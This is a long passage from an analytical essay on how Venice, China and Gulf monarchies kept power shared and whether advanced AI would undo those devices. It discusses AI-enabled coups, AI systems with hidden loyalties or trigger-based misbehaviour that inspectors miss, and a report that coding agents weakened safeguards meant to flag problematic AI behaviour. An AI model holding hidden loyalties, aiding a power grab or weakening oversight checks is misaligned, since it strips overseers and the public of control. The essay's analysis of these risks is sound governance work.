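The council did little in its first years, partly because the law did not apply to the king and crown prince in office in 2006, as Arab News' *Shoura Backs Allegiance Law* reported. King Abdullah consulted it in 2011, when Prince Nayef became crown prince. When Nayef died the next year, Abdullah chose Prince Salman and apparently bypassed the council, according to MEED's *Building a consensus for succession in Saudi Arabia*.

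Qatar has had a Ruling Family Council since 2000. The emir appoints its members, and its main constitutional task is to declare the throne vacant if he dies or can no longer rule. He chooses his heir from among his sons after consulting the family and other notables. These arrangements would not have restrained Emir Hamad, who took power from his father in 1995, survived an attempted counter-coup in 1996 and replaced one son with another as crown prince in 2003. According to Khalaf, every Qatari ruler since 1949 had come to power after his predecessor was forced to abdicate.

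In Kuwait, senior members of the ruling Al Sabah family meet to discuss the succession, but the constitution gave the formal powers to an elected parliament. Parliament had to approve the emir's choice of crown prince, and if it refused, he had to nominate at least three men for it to choose from. Under the 1964 succession law, the cabinet and parliament could also remove an emir who was unfit to rule.

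Oman's family council had the power to choose a new sultan, but declined to use it when Sultan Qaboos died in January 2020. The council had three days to agree on a successor. If it failed, a defence council would confirm the man named in a letter that Qaboos had left. The family asked the defence council to open the letter, which named Qaboos's cousin Haitham. The family may have decided that a public dispute would do more harm than the wrong sultan. Haitham introduced succession by the eldest son the following year, so a future family council will have less to decide.

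### When the family did decide

In 1964 the Saudi family deposed its king without a formal council. King Saud, who had succeeded his father in 1953, caused a financial crisis through his spending. Senior princes made him hand control of the government to his half-brother Faisal in 1958. Saud took back control in 1960 with the help of some younger princes, but had to give it up again two years later. When he demanded his powers back, the senior princes and leading clerics reduced him to a figurehead and then, in November 1964, made Faisal king.

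King Saud's removal is the best case for Herb's theory. Saud had endangered the whole family, so most of his relatives backed Faisal, the stronger claimant, and replaced Saud without a civil war. They could enforce their decision because Faisal's allies controlled the army and the National Guard, which together outnumbered Saud's Royal Guard.

MERIP's *Three Emirs and a Tale of Two Transitions* (2006) describes in detail the other important case, Kuwait in 2006. Kuwait's emirs had mostly alternated between two branches of the family, the Jaber and the Salem. The crown prince, Saad, belonged to the Salem branch and had dementia. In the autumn of 2005 Salem al-Ali, who headed both the National Guard and the Salem branch, proposed that a committee of three run the country. The larger Jaber branch refused, because its leading member, Prime Minister Sabah al-Ahmad, was already running the country.

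The emir died on 15 January 2006, and Saad succeeded him but was too ill to recite the oath of office in parliament. Saad's supporters asked for a special session for the oath. The speaker of parliament, Jasim al-Khurafi, consulted constitutional lawyers and cancelled ordinary sessions to keep the family's factions from making deals with members. The cabinet began the legal procedure for removing an unfit emir. The cabinet and parliament moved slowly to give Saad time to resign, but parliament voted unanimously to remove him on 24 January, before his resignation letter arrived. Sabah took the oath five days later.

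The family had a clear favourite, so the balance of power within it largely determined who would win. But the family could not get the loser to step down in time, so parliament settled the matter. This is the closest any Gulf monarchy has come to having a third party enforce a succession rule. The defeated branch kept the foreign ministry, as Herb's theory predicts, but Sabah then gave the posts of crown prince and prime minister to his own branch. Alternation between the two branches was only a norm, and Sabah was strong enough to ignore it.

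Khalaf is therefore right about the formal councils, which decided neither case. The Saudi council did not yet exist in 1964. But his description of power as highly personalised fits these events less well, because in both cases relatives who held their own offices replaced the ruler.

### Three armed forces

After 1964 the leading Saudi princes divided the armed forces among themselves. Sultan ran the defence ministry from the early 1960s until he died in 2011. Abdullah commanded the National Guard, a separate army that recruited from the tribes, for almost as long, and passed the command to his son Mutaib in 2010. Nayef ran the interior ministry, with its police and domestic intelligence, from 1975 until he died in 2012, and his son Mohammed bin Nayef took over soon afterwards.

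If the three forces were about equally strong, anyone who used one of them to seize power would have had to fight the other two. The king also could not easily dismiss a prince who commanded one of them. Unlike Venetian officials, who served short terms, each prince kept his force for decades and treated it as his own. This made his share of power credible, but it also made the arrangement depend on his staying alive.

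### How one branch took control

Salman became defence minister when Sultan died, and king when Abdullah died in January 2015. His half-brother Muqrin became crown prince and Mohammed bin Nayef deputy crown prince. Salman made his 29-year-old son, Mohammed bin Salman, defence minister and head of a new economic council.

In April 2015 Salman replaced Muqrin with Mohammed bin Nayef and made his son deputy crown prince. The Allegiance Council had supported Muqrin's place in the succession a year earlier, with some dissent. The Media Line's *Trump’s Support Reinforces MbS’s Hold on Power as Succession Nears* reports that the council also approved his replacement.

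At this stage many observers doubted that King Salman's son Mohammed would last. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) argued that his future depended on his standing in the family, since he would lose his father's support when Salman died. This was reasonable, but that prospect also gave father and son a strong reason to remove Mohammed's rivals while Salman was alive. They still compensated some relatives. When Salman gave offices to two of his other sons in 2017, the Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggested that one of the appointments might calm the older brothers Mohammed had overtaken.

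On 21 June 2017 Salman dismissed Mohammed bin Nayef from all his posts and made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Founder to Grandson... Saudis Between Two ‘Bay’ahs’*, 31 of the 34 members of the Allegiance Council supported the change. Nobody outside the family can tell how freely they voted. Press reports, which Saudi officials denied, said guards had held Mohammed bin Nayef in a palace overnight until he agreed to step down.

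In return, the king offered the rest of the family a concession by amending Saudi Arabia's *Basic Law of Governance* (1992) the same day. Once the founder's sons have finished ruling, the king and the crown prince may not descend from the same son of the founder. Mohammed bin Salman could therefore succeed his father, but his own crown prince would have to come from another branch.

Mohammed bin Nayef's young nephew then took over the interior ministry, but in July a royal decree moved its counter-terrorism forces and domestic intelligence to a new agency under the king. That left the National Guard as the only large force outside the control of Salman and his son.

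On 4 November 2017 the king dismissed Mutaib as head of the National Guard. The authorities detained him the same day, along with at least ten other princes and dozens of officials and businessmen, holding many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The government accused them of corruption, and most went free after surrendering money or property. It valued the settlements at more than 100 billion dollars but never published full accounts. As in China, the government may have chosen its targets for political reasons even if the accusations were true.

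In March 2020 the authorities also detained Mohammed bin Nayef and Prince Ahmed, a younger brother of the king whom some relatives had seen as an alternative.

### Which condition had failed?

The Allegiance Council's weakness cannot explain why the balance broke down when it did, because the council had been just as weak under Abdullah, when several branches of the family still shared power.

Another possibility is that the relatives did not think the new crown prince endangered them. In 2017 he was popular with many young Saudis and had the American president's support. This might explain why they accepted his promotion, but not why they did nothing later. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, royal sources told reporters that the council might not accept Mohammed as king. According to Yeni Şafak, the sources said he had destroyed the pillars of the family's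 rule. Some relatives evidently saw a danger by then but could not act on it.

The best explanation is that the relatives no longer had power of their own. Sultan, Nayef and Abdullah, who had each spent decades building up the force he commanded, died within about three years of one another. Mohammed bin Nayef and Mutaib inherited commands but not their fathers' standing among the other princes, and Salman could dismiss them one at a time. When he dismissed Mohammed bin Nayef, Mutaib still had the National Guard but would have had to use it alone against the army, and when Mutaib was dismissed five months later, nobody was left who could have helped him.

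The tendency to join the likely winner united the family against a bad king in 1964, and it probably helped unite the council behind the king's son in 2017. It can end a dispute quickly, but it doesn't help keep power divided afterwards.

Compensating princes with government posts had also become harder. The founder had at least 36 sons. If each had five sons, 180 grandsons would compete for about two dozen ministries. Kuwait had a similar problem. Martin (2020), reviewing a book by Azoulay, reports that the Kuwaiti regime disciplined members of the ruling family when it could not meet their demands. A king who cannot satisfy everyone may prefer to rely on a few close relatives and intimidate the rest.

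If Herb is right, the Saudi monarchy should now be more fragile. Its survival for the nine years since 2017 is weak evidence against him. Between 1945 and 1999, the eight non-dynastic monarchies in his comparison existed for a total of about 250 years, and five of them fell, which is a rate of about 2 percent a year. At that rate, a monarchy that stopped being dynastic in 2017 would have had an 83 percent chance of surviving until now.

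### The Gulf at the end of 2026

King Salman is 90 and still on the throne. In August he renewed the cabinet's four-year term and kept every minister, with Mohammed bin Salman as prime minister, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026). Saudi kings had usually held the premiership themselves. Mohammed also heads the councils for security and for the economy, and his brother Khalid has been defence minister since 2022.

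The Allegiance Council's next important decision will come when Mohammed becomes king and must name an heir. The 2017 amendment excludes his brothers and sons, and LCRS Politica's *Rumours swirl over Saudi succession* mentions princes from other branches, including the minister in charge of the National Guard. But a king can change this law, and an amendment in favour of his brother Khalid or a son would show that the promise of 2017 had not bound him. Emerald Expert Briefings' *Eventual royal succession in Riyadh will be smooth* (2024) predicts that the council will endorse whomever Mohammed chooses. Even an heir from another branch would not show that power was shared again.

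Informal bargaining within Kuwait's ruling family still seemed to restrain the emir, Meshal al-Ahmed, after he suspended parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Parliament had settled the crisis of 2006 and would have voted on his heir. Many Kuwaitis expected him to appoint one of his sons, but he consulted senior relatives and chose Sabah al-Khaled, a former prime minister who belongs to neither the Jaber nor the Salem branch. AGSI's *With New Crown Prince Kuwait Bucks Gulf Succession Trends* describes the choice as a compromise within the family. In August 2026 the cabinet was still approving draft decree-laws, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait Cabinet Approves Major Judicial, Economic Court and Nationality Law Reforms* (2026).

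The hereditary rulers of the United Arab Emirates' seven emirates elect a president from among themselves every five years. In practice he always comes from Abu Dhabi, while Dubai's ruling family supplies the vice-president, who is also prime minister. Mohammed bin Zayed became president in 2022 after his brother died, and the next year he named his own son Khaled heir in Abu Dhabi. In Qatar, Emir Hamad abdicated in 2013 in favour of his son Tamim, who still rules.

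Grabowski, Hartliński and Czulda (2026), in *Transitioning Power*, list ten changes of ruler in the six Gulf monarchies between 2004 and 2023, none of them violent. They conclude that a small circle around the ruler chooses the heir, with few fixed rules.

That circle has become smaller. AGSI describes a trend towards fathers appointing their sons, and towards cabinets with fewer relatives and more technocrats. The Kuwaiti cabinet of May 2024 contained only one member of the ruling family besides the prime minister. Both changes weaken the arrangement Herb described, because a son owes his position to his father and a technocrat is easy to replace. This is true even in countries where nobody has detained any princes.

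### Why the public did not overthrow them

Yom and Gause doubt that family rule explains why Arab monarchies survived the uprisings of 2011, known as the Arab Spring. They offer three other causes:

- Many ruling families had built coalitions that crossed social divisions. The Al Sabah, for example, had the support of Sunni merchants, the Shia minority and the tribes.
- Oil or foreign aid paid for these coalitions. In 2011 Kuwait gave every citizen 3,500 dollars and free food for a year, and Saudi Arabia promised 130 billion dollars for jobs, wages and development.
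- Foreign patrons protected the rulers. When more than 100,000 of Bahrain's 570,000 citizens protested against their government, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent about 1,500 soldiers and police to help suppress them.

Yom and Gause find that each surviving monarchy had at least two of these advantages, and they say two are enough. But Iran's monarchy fell in 1979 despite having oil and American support, and Iraq's fell in 1958 despite having oil and British support. Yom and Gause explain that the fallen kings had neglected to build coalitions, but they say the same of Bahrain's ruling family, which survived. Bahrain's rulers may have survived because their patron was next door and willing to send troops.

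These causes mainly explain how ruling families survive challenges from the public. They explain much less about why a family stays together or how it shares power. Oil money can buy off princes as well as citizens, but a king who controls it can also reward only his favourites. Foreign support can protect the whole family from a revolt or help one member defeat the others. According to Herb's theory, which covers both problems, relatives in the ministries make a coup by outsiders harder, and their bargaining keeps the family united.

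The two accounts only partly conflict. The coalitions, money and patrons that helped the Saudi monarchy survive 2011 were still there in 2017, when the family stopped sharing power. This suggests that none of them had kept power divided within the family.

Sharing power within the family could also make things worse for people outside it. During Bahrain's 2011 protests, the king might have appointed a new cabinet, but Yom and Gause say that powerful relatives, including the prime minister and the military chief, rejected concessions. In Kuwait, many democratic activists wanted a prime minister from outside the ruling family, but the emir could not overcome his relatives' opposition.

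## Would advanced AI remove what made these devices work?

Rulers in Venice, China and the Gulf depended on people who could refuse them. A doge's decisions had no force unless four of his six councillors agreed, and the Saudi princes could depose King Saud because their allies commanded more soldiers than he did. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people, and rules enforced by the threat of refusal might stop working.

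### What a ruler needs other people for

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators need a coalition of supporters. Rulers also need the rest of society to keep working. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power handed it back because so many groups were unhappy with how they governed.

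Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end this dependence. They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and public administration, and that can also control robots. They think it would make it easier for a small group to take power in three ways:

- **Loyal workforces.** A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but developers could build AI systems that obey only him.
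- **Hidden loyalties.** An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and so have far better advice and planning than anyone who opposed them.

They doubt that AI will obey leaders blindly by default, because many people will want it to follow the law. But leaders obviously want obedient systems, and governments may relax their scrutiny in a crisis. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

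For a narrow oligarchy, the most important part of the argument is that a ruler with such a workforce could eventually replace even his closest allies. In selectorate theory, a leader pays his supporters less when he can easily find others. If AI could do their jobs, he would have a practically unlimited supply of replacements and little reason to pay his supporters anything.

Hidden loyalties in AI systems would cause a different problem. A Saudi prince who commanded the National Guard could be fairly sure that its men would follow him. A member of a future ruling group might believe he controlled AI systems that actually answered to a colleague. Nobody would know how power was divided until somebody tested it.

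### The power grab again

In the earlier example, a leader who attempted a power grab could raise the value of his share from 40 to 60 but risked losing everything. If rebellions succeeded half the time, good monitoring was enough to deter him.

Suppose loyal AI systems cut his colleagues' chance of stopping a grab they have detected to 20 percent. The grab is then worth 55.2 to him if the chance of detection is 40 percent, and 50.4 if it is 80 percent. Even if detection is certain, the grab is worth 48, so he gains by seizing power openly.

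His colleagues could still deter him by conceding more to him. He would keep an agreement that gave him 48, so they would have to concede 8 of the 20 he hoped to gain. If rebellion became hopeless, they would have to concede all 20. They could also threaten a harsher punishment, but he would have to lose a further 40 if his grab failed, on top of everything he already stood to lose. A leader who expects prison or death if he falls also has more reason never to step down.

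The Boix and Svolik model gives a similar result. In the earlier example with a council, the same fall in the chance of a successful rebellion raises the patience a leader needs from 0.63 to 0.81, so fewer leaders would share power.

The 20 percent figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how much AI would reduce the chance of a successful rebellion. That depends largely on how many of the people who might refuse an order can be replaced by AI.

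### How far can AI replace skilled staff?

Some of the best current evidence comes from AI companies, which use AI agents heavily and measure the agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

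Coding agents' estimated success rate also varies a lot by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

These figures imply that agents would still need a lot of human help, which people can refuse to give. If a project consisted of ten tasks, each with an independent 46 percent chance of success, agents would complete all ten unaided about once in 2,400 attempts. Even with a 95 percent chance on each task, they would need help with about four projects in ten.

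But a leader does not have to replace everyone. Suppose he needs the work of 100 engineers, and 40 of them would refuse to help him take power. Without AI, he loses two fifths of the work he needs. If AI can do that share, the 60 willing engineers can do the rest, and the other 40 lose their influence.

In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer implies that a team 40 percent smaller with agents would do about as well as a full team without them. Refusal could therefore become much less effective long before AI can do every job.

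The people who remain are still useful mainly for their judgement. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from humans. But they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports an estimate by Anthropic, another leading AI company, that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision.

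Research is also very different from policing a city or collecting taxes. Davidson and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that the AI they worried about was far more capable than anything then available. Governments can also be slow to use even a good system. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe a tax department whose system correctly identified fraudulent firms. Officials had no clear procedure for acting on its findings, and their follow-up was slow and inconsistent.

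No ruler today could replace his army and civil service with AI. But AI is advancing quickly enough in research work that its current limits are weak evidence about what a ruler could do in ten years.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) objects more generally that a concentration of power does not by itself show that people will lose power permanently, and that anyone who predicts this has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Forethought argues that they would fail because AI would replace the people who now do the correcting. This argument works well for strikes and disobedient soldiers, but less well for people the ruler cannot replace.

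### Chips, electricity and other states

A ruler with an AI workforce would still need chips and electricity to run it. Bullock and colleagues cite an analysis that found power supply and chip manufacturing to be the most immediate limits on training larger models. No country makes the most advanced chips by itself, so foreign suppliers could refuse to sell them.

An embargo on chips would work slowly, because installed chips would keep running for years. Cutting off electricity would stop them at once, but power stations are inside the country, where the ruler can guard them and choose who runs them.

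He would also need some engineers. The ability to refuse would pass from a large army to perhaps a few hundred people who maintain the AI systems. He could select, watch and pay a few hundred people much more carefully than a hundred thousand soldiers. But each of them would have less reason to wait for somebody else to object.

Other states are harder to replace than soldiers. A state with strong AI of its own could deter a ruler from attacking it or impose conditions on trade. But foreign governments usually care more about how a country treats them than about how its rulers share power. For example, foreign protection did not keep power divided within the Saudi family in 2017.

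A ruler who still depended on many outsiders might no longer depend on his colleagues. His dependence on outsiders would help his colleagues only if they could influence those outsiders, for example because one colleague had appointed the engineers or controlled the power stations.

### Rivals with AI of their own

The argument is weakest if several members of the ruling group have AI of similar strength. Each could then threaten the others, much as the Saudi princes did when three of them commanded separate armed forces. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities. Davidson likewise says in the AXRP interview that AI gives a leader a big strategic advantage if he can deny his opponents similar systems.

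Competitors can currently follow the leading AI companies fairly closely. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the best models. This shows that knowledge spreads between companies and countries, but members of a single ruling group might still have very unequal access, especially if one of them ran the only project that built the systems.

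A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. A rival seven months behind OpenAI in October would have had agents roughly as good as OpenAI's March agents, whose success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was half that of the October agents.

Fast progress could also upset a balance like the earlier one among three members with power 3, 4 and 5. The strongest would outweigh the other two combined if his power grew by just over 40 percent. At 10 percent a month, with theirs unchanged, that would take four months. The Saudi balance lasted for decades partly because no prince could increase his force that quickly without the others noticing.

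Each member's AI systems must also be free from the other members' control. If one member secretly controlled the systems his rivals relied on, they could not threaten him and might not know it. Comparable AI therefore restores mutual deterrence only if each member can build his own systems or check the ones he receives.

### Would AI help colleagues watch the leader?

AI could also make a power grab easier to notice, because it could review every contract, budget and appointment, which no council of politicians has time to do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI might strengthen institutions by improving their records and reducing corruption, or weaken them by filling posts that people used to hold. The outcome depends on whether AI mainly helps human overseers or replaces them.

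In the power-grab example, better monitoring can deter the leader only if a rebellion has at least a one-in-three chance of success. If the chance is 40 percent, raising the probability of detection from 60 to 90 percent cuts the value of the grab from 45.6 to 38.4, which is just enough to deter the leader.

The leader could use the same tools on his colleagues, as Xi Jinping did with the party's discipline commission. An AI system that read every official's messages and bank records would find more than the commission did, and faster. It would protect shared power only if the leader's colleagues could use it and see its findings even when he tried to stop them.

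### AI as an enforcer of agreements

AI might also supply the independent enforcer that oligarchies have always lacked, which is the opposite of what Forethought fears. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) define artificial general intelligence as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They write that with such AI, groups that disagreed but were willing to compromise could jointly design systems that embodied the compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it.

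Human enforcers, such as Aristotle's neutral arbiters and the Venetian Council of Ten, have ambitions of their own, but an AI enforcer could in principle have no goal except to carry out the agreement.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to keep AI enforcement faithful to the group's agreement. The group could store an AI system that understood the agreement in detail and start a fresh copy to judge each dispute, so that no experience since the founding could have changed its goals. Several copies could judge the same case and decide by majority. Other copies could supervise and repeatedly test the systems that enforced the agreement day to day.

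They think such an institution could pursue its goals for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They do not predict that anyone will set one up. They are fairly sure that AI could preserve the text and meaning of an agreement and that a dominant institution could defend itself, but less sure that the AI systems would keep pursuing the intended goals.

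AI could also stop rulers from ageing, which would remove one of the oldest limits on their power. The Venetians kept reigns short by electing old men, which works only while people age. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most lose power before they die. The effect would probably be larger for entrenched rulers, who more often die in office.

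### What would have to be true?

An AI enforcer would have to follow the agreed rule reliably, but it could deter a single power grab without being perfect. In the example, the leader gives up if the enforcer detects and stops more than a third of attempts. Lasting a long time is much harder, because an enforcer with a 1 percent chance of failing each year would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. A 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years would require an annual risk of failure of about 1 in 10,000.

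Taking a majority vote among several copies of an AI system could reduce random mistakes. If each of three copies had a 1 percent chance of misjudging a case, and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 cases. But copies of the same system are likely to share flaws, and then a majority vote helps very little.

Current AI is not nearly reliable enough for this. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Finnveden and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had solved how to make AI pursue its intended goals, though they expected that enough time and investment would probably solve the version of the problem that matters for an enforcer.

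The rule would also have to be clear enough to apply easily, such as "No one may serve more than two five-year terms." An unwritten norm, such as the Chinese Communist Party's custom of promoting senior Politburo members, is harder to apply.

The members would also have to be sure that none of them could secretly change the enforcer, while building it or later. A hidden loyalty would be disastrous, because every member would have disarmed in reliance on a system that served only one of them. Davidson and his co-authors think such loyalties could be very hard to find, particularly if the inspectors have weaker AI than the developer or cannot see how the developer trained the system. They also note that detection methods will improve.

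Finnveden and colleagues are more optimistic about inspection. Inspectors could use AI at least as capable as the system they were testing, put that system through thousands of simulated situations and examine its internal workings. But the system might misbehave only in response to a signal that the inspectors could not produce, and they would then have to rely on understanding its internal workings or on constant supervision.

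Each member would therefore need his own experts, his own AI and full access to the enforcer. If every member could insist on this, power in the group would already be fairly evenly balanced. Councils face the same difficulty in Boix and Svolik's theory, because they work best where power is already divided. But a council can restrain a leader only while his colleagues are able to threaten him, whereas an AI enforcer might need an even balance only until it was in place. The Saudi princes could perhaps have used such a system to preserve their arrangement after Sultan, Nayef and Abdullah died.

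The agreement would need an amendment procedure, which a leader could also abuse. An AI enforcer that accepted any change approved by a large enough majority would have accepted both the end of China's presidential term limit and the promotion of Mohammed bin Salman to crown prince. To guard against such abuse, it would have to judge whether the members had voted freely, which is much harder than counting votes or years in office. A group could forbid all changes to avoid this problem, but then it could never correct a mistake in the agreement.

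In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that people could control such an enforcer if it were far more intelligent than they are. Legislatures can delegate power to central banks and courts because they can monitor these institutions, judge their performance and take the power back. But a superintelligent system would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. Accountability, legal challenges and the power to shut the system down normally work as separate checks, but here they would tend to fail together because all depend on people understanding what the system is doing.

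Finnveden and colleagues partly avoid this objection, because they think AI of roughly human ability would be enough to enforce an agreement. But an enforcer of human ability could not restrain a member who had built a much stronger system. The agreement would have to stop every member from building one, and the enforcer would have to be able to detect secret attempts. Each member would have to give up the advantage of a more powerful system, and agree to do so before any of them was far ahead.

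Such an enforcer would keep the group's members safe from one another, but it could also make their rule over everyone else much harder to end. One of the main ways such regimes have fallen is that soldiers or police launched a coup or declined to stop one. Finnveden and colleagues point out that this could no longer happen if AI systems loyal to the institution did those jobs.

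## Which devices could restrain a small group that controls advanced AI?

Suppose nine people jointly control the AI systems that run a country's army, police and government. One chairs the group and has allies among the other eight. Most of the nine want to keep sharing power, but no court has authority over them, and they can no longer count on soldiers and officials to refuse an improper order. They could try to copy the devices that Venice, China and the Gulf families used.

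| Device | Version for a group of nine | What would enforce it | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by lot | Lots decide who picks the chair and who reviews him | A draw that every member can check | Rig the draw, or threaten the people it picks |
| Supermajorities | Major decisions need seven votes | Systems that unlock only with seven members' keys | Add loyal members or expel opponents |
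| Short terms | The chair changes every few months | Access that expires by itself | Leave behind systems with a hidden loyalty |
| Review after office | A panel inspects the outgoing chair's records | Records he cannot alter | Get allies onto the panel, or never leave |
| Limits on allies | No network holds more than two seats | Members' right to reject appointments | Keep alliances secret |
| Divided force | Several members command separate AI-run forces | Fear of the other forces | Secretly control a rival's systems |
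| Compensation for losers | Losers keep an income, an office or computing power | Assets the winner cannot reach | Take them back later |

### Lots and supermajorities

The nine could not use the procedure for electing the doge unchanged. One of its rounds elects 45 men, so it needs at least 45 voters. But drawing lots can still give a minority some influence in a very small group.

Suppose five members want one chair and four want another. Under majority rule, the five always win. If the group instead draws three members by lot and requires them to choose the chair unanimously, all three come from the larger faction 12 percent of the time and from the smaller one 5 percent. The other 83 percent of the time, the panel is mixed and has to bargain. Even if mixed panels never agreed and the group drew again each time, the smaller faction would win about 29 percent of the time.

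If a computer draws the names, whoever controls the computer controls the result. Drawing balls from an urn would be safer, and so would a method in which no member has to trust any other. Each member secretly writes a number from 0 to 8 and seals it in an envelope. They open all the envelopes together, add the numbers and divide by nine, and the remainder identifies the chosen member. If even one member picks his number at random and keeps it secret, nobody can steer the result.

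The chair could still threaten or bribe the three members once he knows their names. To prevent this, Venice isolated its electors by boarding up their windows. But a chair whose AI systems had read all his colleagues' messages would already know how to pressure each of them, so isolating the three members might not be enough.

Supermajority rules are easier to transfer. In a group of nine with a seven-vote rule, any three members can block a decision. This protects the chair if removing him takes seven votes, because he needs only two allies to stay for life. But if his powers lapse every six months unless seven members renew them, any three colleagues can end them. A group that fears its chair should therefore require many votes to grant power and few to withdraw it. The drawback is that three members could use their veto to extract concessions from the others during a crisis.

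Cryptography could enforce part of this without a court. A group could split the key to an AI system among nine members so that any seven can unlock it, while six pieces together reveal nothing about the key. But once seven members have unlocked the system, anyone with access to the machines might be able to copy it.

The chair could also change who votes. Suppose he and four allies can admit new members by simple majority. If other decisions require seven votes, he needs only two loyal newcomers to pass them. If they require seven ninths of the members, he needs nine. If he can also expel members by simple majority, he can remove all four opponents. Changes of membership should therefore require at least as many votes as any other decision.

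Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a similar problem for an AI project run by several countries. It recommends giving each country a fixed number of votes. If votes depended on population, a country could seize power by creating digital citizens faster than the others.

No voting threshold helps if members are afraid to vote against the chair. When China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit, only two members voted against the change, so it would have passed under any rule short of unanimity.

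### Short terms and reviews

The nine could let each chair serve for a few months and bar him from returning until others have had a turn. Their AI systems could enforce this by rejecting his commands once his term ends.

The right term length depends on how fast AI is advancing. In the earlier example of three unequal members, growth of 10 percent a month let the strongest outweigh the other two within four months. At that rate, a chair's power could triple in a one-year term. The Venetians could safely give most officials terms of about a year because nothing in their administration grew that fast.

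Rotation also carries a risk that Venice did not face. When a Venetian left office, his successor took over its powers. A chair who supervised the training of AI systems could give them a hidden loyalty that outlasted his term. Forethought describes how such systems could pass that loyalty on to the systems they helped build. If each of nine successive chairs had a 2 percent chance of instilling a hidden loyalty undetected, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 17 percent. Giving the chair no role in training AI systems would be safer.

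A review after each term might uncover such tampering. Suppose the group draws a panel of three by lot from the outgoing chair's eight colleagues:

| Allies among the eight | Panel consists only of allies | Allies have a majority on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 50% |
| 6 | 36% | 89% |

The panel's rules therefore matter as much as the draw. A chair with six allies has little to fear from a panel that decides by majority. But if any one member can put the records before the whole group, he escapes only when all three members are allies. Drawing a new panel every three months helps further, because even with six allies he would get four all-ally panels in a row less than 2 percent of the time.

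The panel would need complete records, so several members should keep their own copies from the start. AI would make the inspection far less work than it was for the Venetian state attorneys.

A harsh review could backfire by making it dangerous to leave office. In the earlier power-grab example, keeping the agreement was worth 40 to the leader, and good monitoring reduced the value of a grab to 36. If he expects a penalty of 10 from a hostile panel after he steps down, keeping the agreement is worth only 30, and the grab becomes the better choice. Venice mostly avoided this problem because nearly all its doges were dead by the time the review began. The nine could limit the penalties to fines and the loss of future office, but the review would then be a weaker deterrent.

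### Allies, weapons and computing power

Venice barred members of one family from sitting together on important committees. A group of nine controlling advanced AI could adopt a similar rule that no family, company or circle of protégés may hold more than two seats. If decisions required seven votes, each would need support from at least four of these networks, and no network could block a decision alone.

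It is hard to know who is allied with whom. Venetian families could be identified by surnames and registers, but no such record would reveal a secret deal that two members made last week. Members could have the right to reject an appointment if they suspected a connection, although a chair could use the same right to keep out his opponents.

AI systems that are meant to check each other could share a hidden loyalty if the same developer built them. The systems that command the army could then help with a coup, and those that watch for coups could fail to report it. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, but adds that this achieves little if those developers all rely on systems from one project.

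Control of force could be divided in two ways. As in Saudi Arabia, several members could each command a separate force and use it against a usurper. Alternatively, the members could share one force that acts only when several of them approve. Forethought favours spreading authority over military AI among several officials, possibly with a judge who can veto orders.

Joint control makes it harder for one person to start a coup. Suppose orders need the approval of three officials out of five, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of secretly working for the chair. The chair then controls a majority about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if a single official approves orders. But if he appoints all five, their loyalties are not independent and the advantage may disappear. Joint control also gives his colleagues no way to fight back if he bypasses the approvals.

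Separate forces avoid that weakness, but only if their commanders are willing to use them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The members could prevent hesitation by programming their forces to respond automatically to an attack on any member, but a false alarm could then start a war that none of them wanted.

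Whichever form they choose, the members would have to divide computing power as well as weapons, because a commander whose drones depend on a rival's data centre doesn't really control his own force.

### Paying the losers

A member who loses a power struggle may accept defeat if he keeps something valuable. In the Gulf this was usually a ministry. Among the nine, it could be a guaranteed income, a seat on the group, or a share of the computing power.

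In the earlier example, a defeated prince has a 20 percent chance of winning a throne worth 50, so fighting is worth 10 to him on average. He would accept a ministry worth 15 instead only if he thought he had at least a two-in-three chance of keeping it.

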